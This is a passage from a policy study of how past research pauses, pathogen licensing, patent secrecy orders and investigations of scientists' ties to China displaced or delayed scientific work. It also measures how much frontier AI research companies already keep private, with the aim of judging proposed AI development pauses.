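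Rutter told the NIH's deputy director informally, and later said he had handled the conversation so as "not to create a need to disclose". On 15 March Goodman called Genentech, the biotechnology company Boyer had co-founded, and his notes of the call read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March.

On 18 April the NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9. Twenty-one days later the team submitted a paper in which it reported using pMB9. In October The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how the group had finished so quickly, when similar experiments at Harvard were taking much longer. By then the journal *Science* had revealed the breach, about six months after Rutter's conversation with the deputy director.

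In a 1995 patent case, a federal judge concluded that the published data had come from the forbidden plasmid. Gilbert, whose team had lost the race, matched the published sequences to Ullrich's notebook as an expert witness. The judge declared the university's patent unenforceable, but an appeals court reversed that part of the ruling in 1997.

The NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July. Waiting for it would have delayed the San Francisco team by less than six months, and using pMB9 would have delayed them by about three. Scientists had accepted a seven-month delay in 1974, when the pause held up all their rivals too. A shorter delay was harder to accept in 1977 because the guidelines let everyone keep working with older plasmids, so a laboratory that waited for a better one could lose to its rivals. Competition encouraged the breach but also helped to expose it, because rivals knew how long the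 work should have taken.

### Two experiments that went abroad

The guidelines required much stricter containment for human DNA. In 1978 Gilbert took a team to England to make bacteria produce human insulin. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that only Britain's looser rules allowed the experiment. It failed because a trace of dried rat DNA had contaminated the human material. Genentech and the City of Hope group succeeded first, that September, with a human gene they had assembled chemically, which avoided the rules for natural human DNA. Gilbert's trip is a clear case of displacement, but it moved only one experiment for a short time. He and his colleagues remained at Harvard and were open about why they had gone to England.

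Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was less open. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into the blood cells of two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's ethics committee had been considering a similar proposal for 14 months and rejected it the day after he treated the Italian patient. Cline had resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. He told neither the patients nor his collaborators abroad that he was using recombinant DNA.

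Rumours spread among blood specialists within months, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. The American rules applied even though Cline had treated the patients abroad. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to many of his funding applications. Cook-Deegan thinks the penalty suited the offence, because Cline had apparently wanted to improve his reputation and the penalty mainly damaged it. When Cook-Deegan wrote, Cline's treatments and the San Francisco experiments were the only known breaches of the guidelines in federally funded research.

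The feared hazards did not appear, and the NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines but never fully ended them. The system of review that followed the temporary pause of 1974 has lasted nearly fifty years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards. The new policy would still bind only institutions that receive NIH support, according to the comparison published by NIH (2026).

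### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*. Both wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus might escape from a laboratory or that terrorists might copy the method.

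The journals' editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, to review the papers. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research on such grounds after submission. The board, which could only advise, recommended publishing the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Like Szilard's 1939 plan for dated manuscripts, this would have given both teams credit for being first while keeping the method secret.

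In January 2012, while the dispute continued, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that they agreed not to make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. They still defended the research but said they wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss it.

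The board reconsidered in March. A foreign government had judged one of the drafts too dangerous to post or email, so officials handed out copies in a conference room near Washington. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the heads of the NIH and of the institute that had funded the research argued for publication, saying the findings would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. The board voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both appeared within a few months.

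The pause lasted much longer than the dispute over the papers. The researchers extended it for almost eight months, until three of the leading ones called for work to resume. In January 2013, a year after the original announcement, 40 scientists declared it over. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions for the research, including the United States, to keep waiting. The American government published its conditions a month later. They required, among other things, that the altered virus could evolve naturally and that there was no safer way to answer the question.

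There is no record of anyone breaking the pause or moving to avoid it. The field was so small that a secret would have been hard to keep. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the board, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest experiments of this kind, so the 39 signatories probably included most of the people who could have broken the agreement. Fouchier and Kawaoka also had little to lose by waiting, because they had already finished their most important experiments, both papers were with journals, and their main competitors had agreed to stop too.

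### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The term "gain-of-function research" covers much harmless work and also experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and this ambiguity caused trouble in the next pause. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to anthrax, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, and a laboratory shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they strengthened the case of scientists who wanted to restrict it.

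On 17 October the government stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause covered every federal agency, so researchers could not avoid it by applying to a different one. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that officials also asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whoever funded it. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy.

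The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein points out that a project that was necessary but could wait did not qualify. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had affected 21 projects and that the agency had exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 were stopped for up to 38 months.

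Nobody seems to have measured the effect on publications the way Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. It would be difficult with 11 projects, since one prolific laboratory could change the result. The evidence about careers comes from interviews. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois told Undark that officials had suspended one of his grants for a few months, although he considered his flu strain low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. The NZ Herald reported that a third flu researcher, Sutton, told his wife it might be time to leave academic research.

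Seema Lakdawala is the clearest example of a researcher who changed topics. She cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own lab at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later, university safety officers brought the police to confiscate weakened bird flu viruses they had mistaken for tightly controlled ones. The FBI called her, and she hired a lawyer. She said she now avoids such experiments. Reporters tend to find the people with the worst experiences, so these accounts show what could happen but not how often it did.

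The uncertainty was hardest on students. Anice Lowen of Emory University described trainees who begin a project and find two or three years later that they cannot finish or publish it. A 38-month pause would take up more than half of a typical American doctorate. An established professor with several grants could work on something else during the pause.

After the pause ended, researchers could still wait years for a decision. A scientist who spoke to Undark anonymously applied in February 2022 for money to study mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19, and NIH sent the proposal for special review. The reviewers rejected it in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The scientist noted that other countries did not have such rules and wondered who would do the work instead. The worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that anyone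 else did the work.

The best-known claim of displacement concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which used NIH money to study coronaviruses. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology reports that Senator Rand Paul accused the NIH of supporting experiments there that violated the pause. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the work, denied that the experiments were gain-of-function research. Even if Paul was right, he was describing a violation by an American funder, not a project that moved abroad to escape the pause. The grant also began in mid-2014, several months before the pause.

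### From a pause to a ban

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research until the government adopted a new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that the NIH told grant holders to identify any of their own projects that might have to stop. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a feature from the Chinese magazine 科技导报, reports that 40 projects were suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

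The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) published on 20 July, turned the suspension into a ban with no end date. Federal money can no longer pay for research that is likely to produce any of seven results, such as making a microbe more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the consequences could be serious. A new independent board must approve projects that might come close to meeting these criteria. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose all federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Designing a dangerous organism purely on a computer generally remains legal.

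Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Science & Technology Review (科技导报) that the policy might be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it was meant to frighten researchers away from infectious diseases altogether. Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 40 projects are to stay suspended in the meantime.

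Earlier policies had not covered research without federal money. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the text of the 2025 order, gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" it. More than a year later, the July policy still left the question to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such research would require a new law. In the meantime, the rules depend on who else funds the institution:

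- A university that receives federal money for the life sciences must report any privately funded gain-of-function research of this kind to the government every year. The policy urges it to prevent such work but does not forbid it.
- A company or institute with no federal money has no duty to report. The government "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar checks, and warns that failing to do so could affect its chances of federal funding or contracts later.

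CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the ban itself currently covers only federally supported work. Licensing rules for particular pathogens still apply to everyone, but a laboratory that never wants federal money can otherwise lawfully continue, and the government may not know. If a university scientist replaces a lost grant with a donor's money, the government will learn about it from the annual report, but the public may not, because officials will treat the report as confidential business information.

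### Why most of them waited

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 bird flu | Funding pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | Nobody by law; biologists everywhere were asked to | 39 signatories, by their own promise | Researchers with US federal money |
| Expected end | After an international meeting | After 60 days | When the government adopted a new policy |
| Actual length | About 7 months | About a year | 38 months |
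| Size of the field | 150 people invited to Asilomar | Perhaps a dozen laboratories | 21 projects |
| Cost of waiting | Low while everyone waited, high under the later guidelines | Low for the leaders, whose papers were finished | High for students and new laboratories |
| Documented displacement | None during the pause; Gilbert's and Cline's experiments later | None | None |
| Supposed displacement | None | None | Research moving to countries with looser rules |

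The absence of documented displacement is most convincing for bird flu, because the researchers were few and knew each other's work. It is less convincing for the funding pause, because nobody tracked what the scientists on the 11 stopped projects did next. The recombinant DNA case suggests that the length of a delay matters less than whether rivals have to wait too.

Whether scientists leave also depends on how long they expect a pause to last. Suppose that a scientist would lose a year of work by moving a laboratory abroad, and that a pause has an 80% chance of ending after two months and a 20% chance of lasting three years. The expected length is 8.8 months (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 36), so a scientist who cares only about lost time should stay. But if the pause continues past the second month, 34 months remain, and the same scientist should leave. A government that announces a short pause and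 then extends it may therefore keep its researchers at first and lose them later. The bird flu researchers stayed through an extension, but they had chosen it themselves and could end it when they liked.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger AI model helps build the next one is about as long as the bird flu pause was meant to be. Few researchers would emigrate to avoid it if they believed it would end on time. But AI companies would lose more by waiting than the virologists did, because they compete for customers as well as credit. If the rule bound only some companies, those companies would be in the position of the San Francisco laboratory in 1977, which broke the rules to save a few months while its rivals kept working.

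## Licences and compulsory secrecy: who leaves, who changes topic

The virologists who stopped work in 2012 expected to start again. A licence requirement has no end date, and working without a licence is a crime, so each laboratory has to decide whether the research is still worth the trouble.

### Licensing dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had trained in microbiology and had ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by post. No law stopped him from owning them, though he later pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress then made laboratories register before they sent or received certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents.

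After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, explains that the list was probably incomplete, because laboratories had to register only if they had sent or received anthrax since 1997. Congress closed the gap with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing a dangerous agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred several groups from select agents, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most citizens of countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. A 2002 law required everyone who held the agents to register and their staff to pass an FBI check.

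Prosecutors soon used the new powers. In July 2002 they charged a student named Foral with keeping anthrax samples that his university said it had ordered destroyed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the Lab, Suspicion Spreads*. More than one prominent scientist announced that they would give up select agents rather than meet the new requirements.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for such effects in American research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus published before and after 2002. For comparison, it used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that scientists can study without a licence.

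The licensed research grew after 2002, with more papers a year, more authors and more newcomers. More institutions took part and worked together. Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign partners. They wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign partners, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The licences did not directly cover most of that work, so a general wariness of foreign partners may better explain the drop.

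The field grew because the government, worried about another attack, increased funding for research on these pathogens while tightening the rules. The cost of each paper also rose, according to figures from the study that Morse reports.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million afterwards | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
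| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (no licence needed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The number of anthrax papers rose while each paper cost 5.7 times as much, so funding must have grown more than fivefold. Papers on *Klebsiella* also came to cost about 1.5 times as much, for reasons unrelated to licences. Adjusted for that, the cost per paper rose to about 3.7 times its earlier level for anthrax (5.7 / 1.5, before rounding) and 1.5 times for Ebola.

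Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect of the licences. Morse notes that the study did not consider what kind of research the money bought. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive and yield few papers, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse works for the agency that helps run the licensing programme and had co-chaired the committee behind the first rules, so he had some reason to defend them, but the objection is sound. Research per dollar might also have fallen after a fivefold increase in funding, even without new rules.

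### Slower work and fewer laboratories

Researchers who stayed in the field worked more slowly. Some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, the army virologist Lisa Hensley recalled that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory. By 2010 newcomers were waiting six to nine months to start training in a less secure one. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany. But she accepted the rules as "the price of doing business", and the government was still paying her to do the research.

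There is less evidence that the licences drove people out. Dias and colleagues found that researchers who published on anthrax and Ebola left the field faster after 2002, while those in the *Klebsiella* group did not. Many of those who left were newcomers, and Morse suggests that some were students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. In publication data, a student who writes one anthrax paper and takes a job elsewhere is indistinguishable from a professor who gives up because of the paperwork.

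Institutions often made the decision to leave. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed people at universities, companies and public laboratories for *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*. Many laboratories had let their registration lapse after the rules changed in 2005. Others left after 2012, when the government required three physical barriers, intrusion alarms and continuing staff checks for work with the most dangerous agents. Checking one employee could cost more than $2,000. A university could limit the cost by letting fewer people into the laboratory, but a public health or veterinary laboratory with shared rooms would have had to vet nearly everyone.

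Companies had another option, which was to pay contract laboratories to do their experiments with select agents. Small companies usually did this, and at least one large drug company closed some of its own laboratories and did the same. The contractors passed the cost of security on to their clients and ultimately to the government, which paid for most of this research. This kind of displacement counts as a change of workplace within the rules. The research became more concentrated and easier for the authorities to see.

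Berger and colleagues also heard that delays led researchers to switch to unregulated topics, and that some experts might take their skills abroad. They did not measure how often either happened. Official counts don't separate the two, but they show an overall decline. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that 324 institutions were registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in May 2008. At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program listed 193 under that agency, about 40% fewer. The number of people with approval fell by about a third, from 13,171 in 2012 to 8,902. The agencies may have changed how they count, and some laboratories no longer needed the agents. The programme gives that reason for the three that withdrew in 2024. But the decline is large, and it fits what the interviewees said about cost.

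The FBI checks excluded very few people. In 2024 they identified 18 people whom the law barred, while the programme granted 4,210 approvals. Expense and delay probably reduced the field much more than the legal bar did. Still, 93% of investigators in a survey that Morse cites agreed that the government should regulate these agents, which may be one reason so few tried to avoid the rules.

### Secrecy orders on patents

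A scientist with a licence can publish the results, while an inventor under a patent secrecy order, like the one George Davida received for his encryption device, keeps the invention but may not talk about it.

Under a 1951 law, the patent office shows applications with possible military uses to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold both publication and the patent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes that orders can cover inventions that individuals or companies own entirely and developed without government money. The mildest orders forbid only export and allow other disclosures for legitimate business. The strictest treat the application as a classified document.

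Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (1982) reports that in fiscal 1979 the US patent office sent about 5% of more than 100,000 applications to the agencies. It issued 243 new secrecy orders, about 40 of them on unclassified research, and renewed about 3,300 old ones. Official figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. About 40% of the new orders were of the mildest kind.

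These totals don't show what inventors do after they receive an order. The best evidence on that comes from the Second World War, when the office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering roughly one patent application in 25. In radar and related fields, the share reached a quarter to a third. The government cancelled nearly all the orders in November 1945, except those on atomic energy. Historians can therefore see who received them and what happened next, which is impossible for orders still in force.

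*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares companies' patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications that the government made secret. All the companies in the main comparison had patents from before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order. The larger the share of a company's applications made secret in a field of technology, the more likely the company was to stop patenting in that field. The effect lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended.

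Small companies and companies without wartime research contracts accounted for most of the change. A contractor could sell a secret invention to the government and ask permission to share it with military suppliers. Other companies could neither sell the invention nor stop competitors from developing something similar. Some stopped patenting altogether, especially those that had specialised in a single field. National Cash Register also risked losing its British patent rights, because the American order forbade it to go ahead with an application in Britain.

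Daniel Gross thinks it more likely that these companies changed what they worked on than that they kept their inventions as trade secrets. If they had simply swapped patents for trade secrets, large companies should have responded most, but they responded least. This evidence is indirect, so he cannot rule out that the companies kept inventing in secret. If they did, the secrecy orders pushed research out of sight even after the government had lifted them. Officials from several agencies worried in August 1945 that a peacetime version of the policy might likewise drive invention underground. The displacement share for these companies is therefore unknown.

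Gross also examined whether secrecy held back other inventors. He compared secret patents by filing date, since an application filed in 1940 might stay secret for five years, while one filed in early 1945 stayed secret for only months. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading because the government had picked out important inventions. Among companies without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after adjusting for differences among ordinary patents filed in the same years. Patent examiners chose most citations at the time, so the citations show whether others were inventing related things, not whether they had read the patent.

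The gap was largest among patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Long secrecy thus seems to have delayed related inventions without ending whole lines of research. Sales of the secret inventions followed a similar pattern. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical maker, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as the others.

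The policy also kept the inventions secret for a few years, as the government wanted. Gross took about a hundred new technical words from the titles of secret patents and tracked their use in other patents and a large collection of books. Their use jumped in 1945, as the orders ended, which suggests that few of the secrets had leaked. But the policy drove some private companies out of the fields the government cared about most.

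### Careers without public credit

The Atomic Energy Act covered later nuclear research as well as the bomb project, so the government needed scientists who would accept secrecy long after the war. Even cleared readers could have trouble finding earlier work. Wallerstein notes that the wartime research office printed only 250 copies of the reports summarising its results. The office published some other research openly, including much of MIT's radar work, which helped universities and industry in many countries, among them the Soviet Union.

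The laboratories that made weapons and codes gradually built their own version of academic life. *Secret Science* (2000), by the historian Peter Westwick, describes how scientists at the national laboratories formed a classified community with its own conferences and journals. The NSA started a technical journal for cleared staff only in 1956, and also a mathematical society that ran essay contests. From 1969 the *Journal of Defense Research* published secret papers on military technology. Scientists who wrote for these journals could still be first with a result and be cited by colleagues, but they had few readers.

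Students could start a career in classified research early, since some universities in the 1950s accepted classified theses that only cleared examiners could read. The Naval Postgraduate School in California, whose students are mostly military officers, still accepts them. An officer returning to a military post loses little by writing one, but a student who hopes to become a professor elsewhere could not show it to a hiring committee.

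Prizes and reputation made up for some of the lost credit. The government created the Ernest Orlando Lawrence Award in 1959, and one of its first winners was John Foster, a bomb designer at the Livermore laboratory in California. The public could learn of his award without learning the details of his designs. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore in the 1980s and later, found that designers earned respect mainly through the nuclear tests they worked on, and that their reputations spread by word of mouth. National laboratories also let many scientists keep some public credit by publishing unclassified research alongside their secret work.

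These substitutes work best for people who stay. A bomb designer with a strong reputation at Livermore or Los Alamos gets little credit for it at a university, where colleagues cannot read the reports it is based on. Secret recognition therefore makes it harder for scientists to leave, which helps a government keep a secret programme going and would help a company in the same way.

### How MIT and Stanford separated from secret research

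Around 1970 some universities decided that secret research did not belong on campus, more because of the Vietnam War than because of concerns about scientific credit. By 1969 MIT's two military laboratories brought in about half of its budget. The Instrumentation Laboratory, one of the two, had designed the navigation system for the Apollo moon landings and was also working on guidance for nuclear missiles. Students and professors held a one-day research stoppage in March 1969, and demonstrators picketed the laboratory in November.

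MIT announced in 1970 that it would give up the laboratory, and in 1973 it became an independent organisation named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. It stayed near the campus in Cambridge and designed guidance systems for the next submarine missiles. MIT kept its other military laboratory, Lincoln, which was at an air force base outside Boston. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who sat on the panel that reviewed both, opposed the war but wanted to keep the laboratories at MIT, where students and colleagues could see what they were doing and object.

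For nine days in April 1969, protesters occupied a Stanford electronics laboratory that did secret military research. The university then agreed to end classified research on campus. It also cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute, a large contractor that Stanford's trustees had founded in 1946. Many protesters had instead wanted the university to take closer control of the institute and stop its military projects. Some of the laboratory's classified work moved to the institute, which Stanford no longer controlled.

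Columbia, Cornell and Michigan also separated from military laboratories between the late 1960s and early 1970s. In each case the research was still legal and the government was still willing to fund it, so almost all of it could continue with much the same staff. The displacement share was probably close to 100%. The universities' rules against secrecy, adopted by people who valued openness, moved secret research to places where professors and students knew less about it.

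After the separation, professors who depended on publication stayed on campus and did open research, while engineers who preferred military work went with the laboratories. Few had to change topic. If a university banned commercial AI research on campus today, the result would probably be the same, since companies already employ many of the people who do it and would gladly hire more.

### Open research as government policy

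The government also had to decide how far to control unclassified university research. In early 1980 it told the organisers of a conference on bubble memory, a way of storing computer data, that they needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries. The same month, the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists for a meeting on nuclear fusion. Officials found it hard to separate science from technology. In microelectronics, Wallerstein writes, basic physics research often took place alongside the development of manufacturing methods.

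In September 1985 President Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-189, that settled the general policy. Under it, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. When national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Congress can still impose other limits by law. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive two months after the September 2001 attacks.

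Export rules give a university a strong reason to refuse secrecy clauses. They exempt research that the university is free to publish, so foreign students can work on it without a licence. If the university lets a sponsor forbid publication, it can lose the exemption and may have to keep some of its foreign students out of the laboratory. Most leading universities therefore let sponsors delay a paper only briefly, usually by 30 to 90 days, to remove confidential information or apply for a patent. Stanford generally allows up to 90 days. A sponsor that wants longer secrecy has to take the project to a contractor, a national laboratory or its own staff.

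A company's unpublished research falls outside the directive's definition. The government promised not to restrict research that scientists share, so an AI company that stops publishing its methods also gives up the clearest protection against export controls on them. Few companies seem to have minded, since they gain more by keeping the methods from competitors.

### Scientists with ties to China

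Fear of prosecution can change research even where no rule forbids it. In 2018 the NIH began asking universities about grant holders who might have hidden foreign funding or positions, mostly in China. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative that November to prosecute economic espionage, and some of its best-known cases concerned professors accused of leaving Chinese ties off grant forms. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that at least 54 scientists lost their jobs after the NIH inquiries. Scientists could still legally work with Chinese colleagues on almost any subject, as long as they disclosed what the rules required.

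In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues followed the publications of more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2015 to 2021. Scientists who had previously worked with partners in China became less productive after the investigations began. The natural comparison is with scientists who had partners in other countries, who had similar careers and also depended on foreign collaboration. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, shows that citations to papers written with Chinese partners fell sharply after 2018 relative to citations to papers written with other foreign partners.

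The researchers also interviewed scientists, including some who had not been investigated but still felt they had to choose between American grants and their partners in China. Many who made that choice moved to other topics. A project often depends on a partner's patients, samples or equipment, so a scientist who drops the partner may have to drop the subject too. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the pandemic disrupted travel and laboratories in the last two years of the study, though it disrupted work with other countries as well.

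In the winter of 2021 to 2022, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In the results, published in 2023, 61% said they had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about emigrating may never do it.

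Xie's group also used the addresses on published papers to count how many such scientists moved away. The number rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, and by then two thirds of those leaving went to China. Departures sped up after the China Initiative began, but the investigations cannot explain the whole increase. Departures were already rising before 2018, while China was spending heavily on research and recruiting scientists from abroad.

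The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, a month after dropping its case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. By then the fear had spread far beyond the people under investigation. Unlike pathogen researchers, who knew which organisms were on the list and what a licence required, scientists with Chinese partners had trouble telling which old contact or incomplete form might end a career. The safest course was to avoid China, federal money or the United States. An AI licence with equally unclear conditions could have a similar effect, particularly because many researchers at American AI companies were born in China. Some of them might then continue their work there, in the country opponents of a pause most fear will overtake the United States.

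## How much AI research was already private

Most of the scientists in the earlier cases were publishing freely when the restriction began, so a later drop in their papers was evidence of the restriction's effect. Frontier AI companies had stopped publishing much of their work years before their chief executives called for a slowdown. Some of the secrecy that people might blame on a pause would therefore exist without one. Measuring the effect of a pause would first require knowing how much research would be kept private anyway.

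### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

Universities produce most AI papers, but companies build almost all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies built 87 of them alone and five more with universities.

| Measure | Companies | Universities |
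|---|---|---|
| Notable models built alone, 2025 | 87 | 1 |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| New AI PhDs hired in the US and Canada, 2024 | 288 | 145 |

AI looks like an open and growing field if measured only by its published papers, which rose from 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. A pause on frontier training would barely affect that total, because few of the papers come from the organisations that do the training.

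Companies also write fewer of the most cited AI papers than they used to. They produced 17 of the top 100 from 2021 and 19 from 2022, but only six from 2024. These figures somewhat overstate the decline because they exclude papers that companies wrote with authors outside industry. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one must have been excluded for this reason. Chinese researchers also contributed to more of the top 100, 41 in 2024 compared with 33 in 2021, which may have displaced some company papers. Still, companies' share fell while they were building nearly all the notable models.

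Developers also disclose less about their notable models than they used to. In 2020 about as many notable models came with open training code as without any. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models.

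Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power a company used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates this from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design. If it knows neither, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training computing power is known. This last method would mislead a regulator if a company had secretly found a more efficient way to train, because the company would need less computing power to reach the same score.

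### The transparency scores

Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the broadest measure of what AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the data, labour and computing power behind their main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

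Changes in the researchers' methods may explain part of both the rise and the fall in scores. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on about 17 questions each. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and six companies, including Anthropic, did not prepare reports. Scores fell by 29 points for Meta, 37 for Mistral and 14 for OpenAI, but part of each fall could come from harder questions.

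A few cases avoid this problem. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed that it had trained its main model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2025 it did not disclose the figure, although it was still one of the most open companies in the index. Companies were generally most secretive about training data and training compute, and a government would need to know the compute to enforce a training threshold.

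Some companies make money and still disclose a great deal. IBM scored 95, and the other two leaders, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. The companies closer to the frontier disclosed much less. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. A company that publishes a model's weights may still disclose little about how it made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download models, but they averaged 30.

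The index covers only each company's flagship model, so a company could score well while keeping a stronger model and the research behind it entirely private.

### Three decisions to publish less

The first AI group to stop publishing by default was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

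Soares was mainly worried about safety, because an idea that helps people control AI might also help them make it more powerful, and it can take years to find out. He compared this to probability theory, which cannot identify a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering methods that can. He also wrote that his colleagues had been avoiding promising ideas because they feared where publication might lead, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. The policy would also save them time explaining half-formed ideas, though Soares admitted that working with outside researchers would become harder.

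MIRI had no product to protect, and no regulator had asked it to keep its research private. Donors paid for its work, so its researchers could do without publications more easily than university scientists could. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the decision would at least provide data on what happens when a group stops sharing its research. Two years later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less progress than the institute had expected and said it was scaling the research back. But MIRI had started new lines of research when it adopted the policy, and those could have failed even if it had published them.

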